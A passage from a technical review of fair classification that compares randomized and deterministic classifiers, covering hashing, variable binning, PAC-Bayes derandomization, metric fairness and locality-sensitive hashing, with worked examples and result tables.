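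### When a fair rule needs chance

Since some randomness is lost or imitated in any conversion, it matters how much of it a good classifier needs in the first place. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give a small example in which it is indispensable. Scaled up to 800 people, it looks like this:

- Group A has 400 people with identical records, of whom 300 are true positives.
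- Group D has 200 people with that same record, of whom 100 are true positives.
- The other 200 people in group D have a different record, and none of them is a true positive.

Both groups must have the same acceptance rate. A fixed classifier must accept either everyone in group A or no one, so it must do the same with group D. Either way, it makes 400 mistakes. A randomized classifier can accept each member of group A with a probability of one half, accept the 200 people in group D with the first record, and refuse the rest. Both acceptance rates are then 50%, and the expected number of mistakes falls to 300. Hashing wouldn't help, because all of group A would get the same cut-off.

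Agarwal and Deshpande show that the most accurate rule with equal acceptance rates needs randomness for at most one probability level in each group. The rule ranks a group's members by the probability that their true label is positive, accepts from the top down, and chooses at random only among those tied at the cutoff. The result assumes that the classifier may use group membership and that the developer knows the true probabilities.

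Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, reach a similar result for any performance measure that depends only on the rates of true and false positives and negatives, and that never falls when a mistake is corrected. They show that for any stochastic classifier, there is a threshold rule at least as good. The rule classifies a case as positive if its probability of being positive is above some threshold t, as negative if it is below t, and at random only if it is exactly t.

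Singh and Khim's numerical example spreads cases evenly over the range from 0 to 1. The probability that yes is correct is 0 in the lowest third, ½ in the middle third and 1 in the top third. The measure is the share of true positives times the share of true negatives. A rule that accepts half of the middle third at random scores (5/12)², or 25/144, while one that accepts or refuses the whole middle third scores 1/6, or 24/144. A fixed rule that accepts every case above the midpoint of the range also accepts half of the middle third, so it scores 25/144 too. Singh and Khim state that no deterministic classifier can do better than 1/6, but that is true only of rules that depend on the probability alone.

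Hashing also works because it uses differences between people to split a group with equal scores. When the people at the cut-off have identical records, as in Agarwal and Deshpande's group A, splitting them requires chance. This agrees with the lower bound in Theorem 1.

Some new methods still use randomization. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) adjust a trained classifier by randomly mixing cut-offs within each group, but they choose the mixture that changes the fewest decisions on average.

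### Guarantees for a single model

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of statistics that provides guarantees for models drawn at random from a learned distribution. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, point out that this is no use for a task such as breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer. They derive guarantees for a single fixed model h from the equation

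R(h) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a)

R(h) is the error rate of the fixed model h, and R(Q) is the average error rate of the random models. The random models have an average error rate of a on the cases that h gets right and b on the cases it gets wrong. When h is a weighted majority vote, b is at least ½, because the vote is wrong only when models with at least half the weight are wrong. In the worst case, a = 0 and b = ½, and the vote's error rate is twice the random models' average.

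A better lower limit on b gives a tighter guarantee. With weights of 60% and 40%, the vote is wrong only when the heavier model is wrong, so b is at least 0.6. If the mixture of A and B errs on 11.6% of people, the vote errs on at most 0.116/0.6, or 19.3%. In the earlier example the vote simply copies A, which errs on 10%, so the 19.3% limit is valid but loose. In experiments, Leblanc and Germain obtained bounds up to twice as tight as those of popular alternatives, though sometimes with lower accuracy.

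Such a limit on error doesn't apply to fairness, which depends on the difference between two groups' rates. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with an equal mixture of two classifiers. One accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and the other does the reverse. Both are as unfair as possible, but the mixture accepts half of each group. If the mixture used the first classifier 51% of the time, the groups' acceptance rates would differ by only two percentage points. A majority vote would then always follow the first classifier, accepting everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

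Bastian and colleagues therefore compute an upper and a lower limit on each group's rate under the fixed classifier. They subtract each group's lower limit from the other group's upper limit, and the larger result is the most the two rates can differ. Their algorithm trains a majority vote to make this guarantee and the one on error as strong as possible. The guarantees were tight except for the fixed classifier on medical survey data, the dataset with the most features. On COMPAS, and on Adult with gender as the protected trait, the fixed classifier had a lower error rate than the randomized one but a larger difference in positive rates.

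### A rule that is almost fixed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend the analysis to tasks with more than two possible answers. They prove that an optimal fair classifier can give each answer a score, choose the highest, and randomize only between tied answers. If every group must receive each answer at a similar rate, the score of answer i for a person x is

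βᵢ(x) = ηᵢ(x) + Σ λᵢₐ × (1 − pₐ(x)/ωₐ)

where the sum runs over the groups a. Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability that answer i is correct, pₐ(x) is the probability that the person belongs to group a, and ωₐ is that group's share of the population. The constraint weights λᵢₐ, which can be negative here, raise or lower the score according to the person's likely group.

This rule is hard to learn from limited data, so Zhang and colleagues smooth it by choosing answer i with a probability proportional to exp(βᵢ(x)/τ). They describe the result as "already nearly deterministic" when τ is small, but how close it comes also depends on the gap between the scores. If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time with τ = 0.02, but only 88% of the time with τ = 0.05. The experiments used both values.

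They compared randomized and fixed versions of two methods on four datasets, allowing a difference in rates of at most 0.001. One method enforces fairness during training, and its fixed version is a single model trained with the final constraint weights. The other adjusts a finished model, and its fixed version always picks the most probable answer. The table shows the remaining unfairness, averaged over three runs. ENEM contains Brazilian exam results, ACSIncome US census data, and CelebA photographs of faces.

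| Dataset | During training, randomized | During training, fixed | After training, randomized | After training, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | 0.0054 | 0.0065 |
| ENEM | 0.0187 | 0.0293 | 0.0057 | 0.0074 |
| ACSIncome | 0.0259 | 0.0332 | 0.0553 | 0.0586 |
| CelebA | 0.0160 | 0.0169 | 0.0171 | 0.0183 |

Replacing the randomized classifier with a fixed one increased unfairness in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a small amount, and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In all eight, the randomized version already exceeded the permitted 0.001 by more than the switch added. The mixtures in the 2019 experiments combined a handful of separate models, which can disagree about many people, so a simple cut-off could change the results far more there.

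## Whether similar people get the same answer

Hashing gives every distinct set of features its own cut-off, so a trivial difference between two people can decide the outcome. Suppose two loan applicants are alike except for one dollar of income, and the stochastic classifier accepts each with a probability of about one half. Their hashed answers will differ about half the time, and when they do, the only reason the lender can give the refused applicant is the hash.

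Spam filters have a similar problem. A hashed filter gives identical copies of a message the same answer, but Cotter and colleagues point out that a spammer can send many versions that differ only in whitespace. Each version gets a new cut-off, so this works as well against a hashed filter as sending identical copies does against a stochastic one.

Cotter and colleagues use "orderliness" as an informal term for how consistently a classifier treats identical and similar inputs. The stochastic classifier is the least orderly because it can give different answers for the same input. The hashed classifier always gives the same answer for the same input but may treat near-identical inputs differently. Thresholding is the most orderly because it applies the same cut-off of one half to everyone.

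### Group rates and similar individuals

The constraints in both 2019 papers concern averages over groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from individuals and require a classifier to treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, usually from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no answers, one version of their condition is

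|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two people are 0.05 apart and one has a 60% chance of acceptance, the other's chance must be between 55% and 65%.

Equal group rates don't ensure that similar people get the same answer. A company could make offers to two groups at the same rate while deliberately choosing unsuitable members of one of them. Dwork and colleagues prove that treating similar people alike ensures equal group rates only when the groups are close in Earthmover distance, which measures how far the members of one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group.

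Their condition applies to probabilities, not to the answers drawn from them. A stochastic classifier that accepts everyone with a probability of 0.51 satisfies it, even though two identical people can get opposite answers. Cotter and colleagues apply the principle to the answers themselves, so they treat randomness as a flaw in a classifier. By that standard, even thresholding is imperfect, because similar people just on either side of its boundary get different answers, but it separates far fewer similar pairs than hashing does.

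Cotter and colleagues add that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust the mechanism, whatever their own result. Disorder, or even randomness, might then be desirable. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend this view for goods such as jobs and organs. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person with a slightly weaker claim to a good should still have some chance of getting it. In a lottery weighted by claims, two patients with claims of 0.9 and 0.8 on one kidney would have chances of 53% and 47%, whereas a fixed rule would always choose the first patient.

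Jain and colleagues also worry about people who are rejected by one decision-maker after another. If ten employers all use one fixed rule that selects the same 10% of applicants, 90% of applicants get nothing. If each employer instead picked 10% by an independent, unweighted lottery, 35% would get nothing. Hashing wouldn't help if all ten used the same hash function, because the same people would lose every time. In their acknowledgments, Cotter and colleagues thank Nathan Srebro for pointing out that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one is not necessarily an improvement.

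### Pre-clustering and variable binning

Cotter and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The first, pre-clustering, puts similar inputs into the same cluster before hashing, so they share a cut-off. If f(x) also changes smoothly, most similar people within a cluster get the same answer. But the developer must decide who counts as similar, and similar people on opposite sides of a cluster's border may still get different cut-offs.

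Larger clusters also make the group rates less accurate. If f(x) = 0.51 for everyone and there are 25 equal clusters, the hashed classifier's acceptance rate is typically off by 0.10. A developer who needs accurate rates may have to use clusters too small to keep similar people together.

The second remedy, variable binning, works only for stochastic ensembles, which pick one of several fixed classifiers at random. It divides each cluster among the classifiers in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the ensemble uses classifier A 60% of the time and classifier B 40% of the time:

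1. The program gives each person in the cluster a score between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a random shift, which is the same for the whole cluster, and drops any whole number from the result.
3. It uses A if the result is below 0.6 and B otherwise.

With a shift of 0.3, a person with a score of 0.2 moves to 0.5 and gets classifier A, while a person with a score of 0.5 moves to 0.8 and gets classifier B. People with similar scores usually get the same classifier. Because the bins match the classifiers' probabilities, the method needs fewer bins than hashing does. Its error bound is like hashing's, but without the terms for rounding the cut-offs.

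In the experiments, the program projected each person's features onto a random direction, divided the range into 25 clusters of equal width, and used the person's position within a cluster as the score. Cotter and colleagues found the random shifts unnecessary and set them to zero. The guarantee depends on those shifts, so it doesn't cover the version they tested.

On the ROC task, Gupta and colleagues varied the number of bins and averaged the results over 50 random draws. Using more bins made the hashed classifier less orderly but brought it closer to the stochastic one. With only a few bins, variable binning generally came closer than hashing with the same total number of bins.

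The table shows the gaps between variable binning and the stochastic model on test data. The number in brackets is the largest gap in the fairness measure, and the last column gives hashing's fairness gap on the histogram task for comparison.

| Dataset | ROC curves, variable binning | Histograms, variable binning | Histograms, hashing (fairness only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.000 (0.02) | 0.001 (0.14) | 0.03 |
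| COMPAS | 0.002 (0.02) | 0.007 (0.07) | 0.06 |
| Law School | 0.000 (0.02) | 0.002 (0.06) | 0.01 |
| Adult | 0.002 (0.01) | 0.000 (0.04) | 0.01 |
| Wiki Toxicity | 0.013 (0.01) | 0.003 (0.18) | 0.01 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 0.001 (0.01) | 0.005 (0.08) | 0.07 |

Variable binning followed the stochastic model closely on the ROC task. For the histograms, Cotter and colleagues write that hashing and variable binning "yield comparable performance on most datasets". That is accurate for the squared error, but variable binning had a larger fairness gap than hashing on all six datasets. The original constraint allowed a gap of only 0.01, so gaps of 0.14 and 0.18 are serious. Even plain averaging, which they say fails on four of the datasets, never had a larger fairness gap than variable binning.

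On Wiki Toxicity the gap was already 0.13 on the training data, so noise in the test sample can't be the main cause. The cause may be that members of the protected group bunch together along the chosen direction, so one classifier handles too many of them.

### Whether group fairness requires disorder

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers reviewed the paper by Cotter and colleagues favourably. The third agreed that orderly classifiers are better for individual fairness but saw no reason why they should be worse for group fairness. In the experiments, group rates improved as the number of bins grew, but the reviewer thought this did not prove that group fairness needs disorder.

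Theory supports the reviewer. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the most accurate classifier for two groups whose acceptance rates may differ by only a set amount. When the probability of a positive label varies continuously within each group, this classifier is a fixed cut-off for each group:

½ + t/(2p₁) for one group and ½ − t/(2p₀) for the other

Here p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population, and t depends on how strict the requirement is. With shares of 80% and 20% and t = 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.56 for the larger group and 0.25 for the smaller one. Within each group, no one is refused while someone with a lower probability is accepted. But a person with a probability of 0.4 is accepted in the smaller group and refused in the larger one. Whether this breaks the principle that similar people should be treated similarly depends on whether the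 distance measure takes group membership into account.

Only ties at the cut-off still require a random decision, as in Agarwal and Deshpande's example. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. The 2019 experiments concern the narrower problem of copying a particular mixture of classifiers that disagree with one another. Disorder helps with this, but a developer who can estimate the true probabilities well may not need such a mixture.

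### One cut-off for everyone, or many

Cotter and colleagues left open how far a fixed classifier can preserve both group rates and orderliness. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, took up the question with a looser version of Dwork and colleagues' condition. A stochastic classifier is metric-fair with parameters α and β if, for every pair of people,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ α × d(x, y) + β

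If a classifier is drawn at random from a family and then held fixed, the left side becomes the probability that it gives the two people different answers.

Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can be almost as unfair by this measure as tossing a separate coin for each person. They imagine a set of people who are very close together, half with f(x) just above 0.5 and half just below. The stochastic classifier treats them almost identically, but hashing gives any two of them opposite answers with probability close to 0.5. This is a worst case; if f(x) were 0.99 for both people, their answers would differ only about 2% of the time.

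The simplest way to avoid this is to draw one cut-off at random and use it for everyone. Two people x and y then get different answers only if the cut-off falls between f(x) and f(y), which happens with probability |f(x) − f(y)|. This preserves metric fairness apart from a small rounding error, but the group rates can be far from their expected values. If f(x) = 0.51 for everyone, there is a 51% chance that the classifier accepts everyone and a 49% chance that it accepts no one.

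Wu and colleagues' own method comes between these two. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts people into buckets so that the probability of separating two people equals the distance between them. For example, if the distance is the share of yes-or-no features on which two people differ, the hash function can pick one feature at random and sort people by their answer. It then separates two people who differ on one feature in 20 with a probability of 5%. An ordinary hash function then gives each bucket its own cut-off, so the method amounts to pre-clustering with randomly drawn clusters.

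The guarantee follows from two cases. If two people share a bucket, their answers differ with probability |f(x) − f(y)|. If they don't, they have independent cut-offs, and one may pass while the other fails even when their values of f are equal. Combining the cases, for f(x) ≤ f(y), the probability of different answers is at most

[α + 2f(x)(1 − f(y))] × d(x, y) + β + ε

where ε is a rounding error of 2/k for k possible cut-offs. The term 2f(x)(1 − f(y)) is never more than one half, so the parameters grow from (α, β) to at most (α + ½, β + ε).

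In an example with α = 1, β = 0 and k = 500, Wu and colleagues conclude that, with a probability of at least 3/4, the drawn classifier gives the same answer to at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 1/20. On average, at most 1.5 × 0.05 + 0.004, or 7.9%, of these pairs get different answers. The step from this average to the 76% has a gap, because it uses Chebyshev's inequality and needs the variance to be at most the square of the average, but the proof shows only that the variance is at most the average. Markov's inequality, which doesn't involve the variance, gives 76% with a probability of at least 2/3, or 68% with a probability of at least 3/4.

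The table compares the three methods when f(x) = 0.51 for everyone and k is very large. The typical error is the standard deviation of the acceptance rate. For locality-sensitive hashing, this error depends on the average distance between people, because people who are close together tend to share a cut-off. The table assumes an average distance of 0.9.

| Method | Chance that two people 0.05 apart get different answers | Typical error in the acceptance rate |
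|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hashing, 10,000 equal clusters | 50% | 0.005 |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 2.5% | 0.16 |
| One random cut-off for everyone | 0% | 0.50 |

If the average distance were 0.5, the error for locality-sensitive hashing would be 0.35. Combining several hash functions separates more people, but it also separates similar people more often.

The same calculation applies within a protected group. If its members resemble one another, many share a cut-off, and the group's acceptance rate can be far from its rate under the stochastic classifier. Wu and colleagues left the effects on protected groups to future work.

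Metric fairness also limits what people can gain by altering their features. Wu and colleagues show that if the cost of a change equals the distance moved, the expected gain minus the cost is at most (α − 1) × cost + β. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.004, a change that costs 0.05 brings an expected net gain of at most 0.029. This bound assumes that people act before the program draws the final classifier, so it doesn't cover a spammer who can keep testing new versions of a message on a filter already in use.

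### Choosing a measure of similarity

Wu and colleagues' method works with any stochastic classifier, however it was trained, but the developer must find a suitable distance measure that has a locality-sensitive hash family. Such families exist for several standard distances, though not all. The buckets can use different features from those the classifier uses, so a developer can base similarity only on traits that should count.

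Choosing a measure of similarity is still difficult in recent work. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, relax the pairwise condition by comparing each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. This shows which people the model treats inconsistently, but Zhao and Ng stress that the result depends critically on how the developer defines who is similar.

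In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) also study random cut-offs, but when people can spend resources to improve their features. With a fixed cut-off, everyone close enough to reach it does and is accepted, while someone slightly further away doesn't try and is refused. Zuo and Khalili prove that drawing the cut-off at random from a range removes this jump in expected outcomes, and they use a linear program to find the most accurate distribution.

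They measured unfairness by dividing the difference between two people's outcomes by the distance between them, then taking the largest value for any pair. On simulated credit scores, a random cut-off reduced unfairness from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. The difference between the racial groups' acceptance rates stayed at about 0.355, so greater individual fairness did not reduce group fairness there. On law school data, reducing unfairness from 3.16 to 0.56 lowered the F1 score more, from 0.680 to 0.587.

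These scores are calculated from expected outcomes for the random cut-off but from actual answers for the fixed one. Zuo and Khalili's program draws a new cut-off for each prediction, so the same applicant can still be accepted one day and refused the next.
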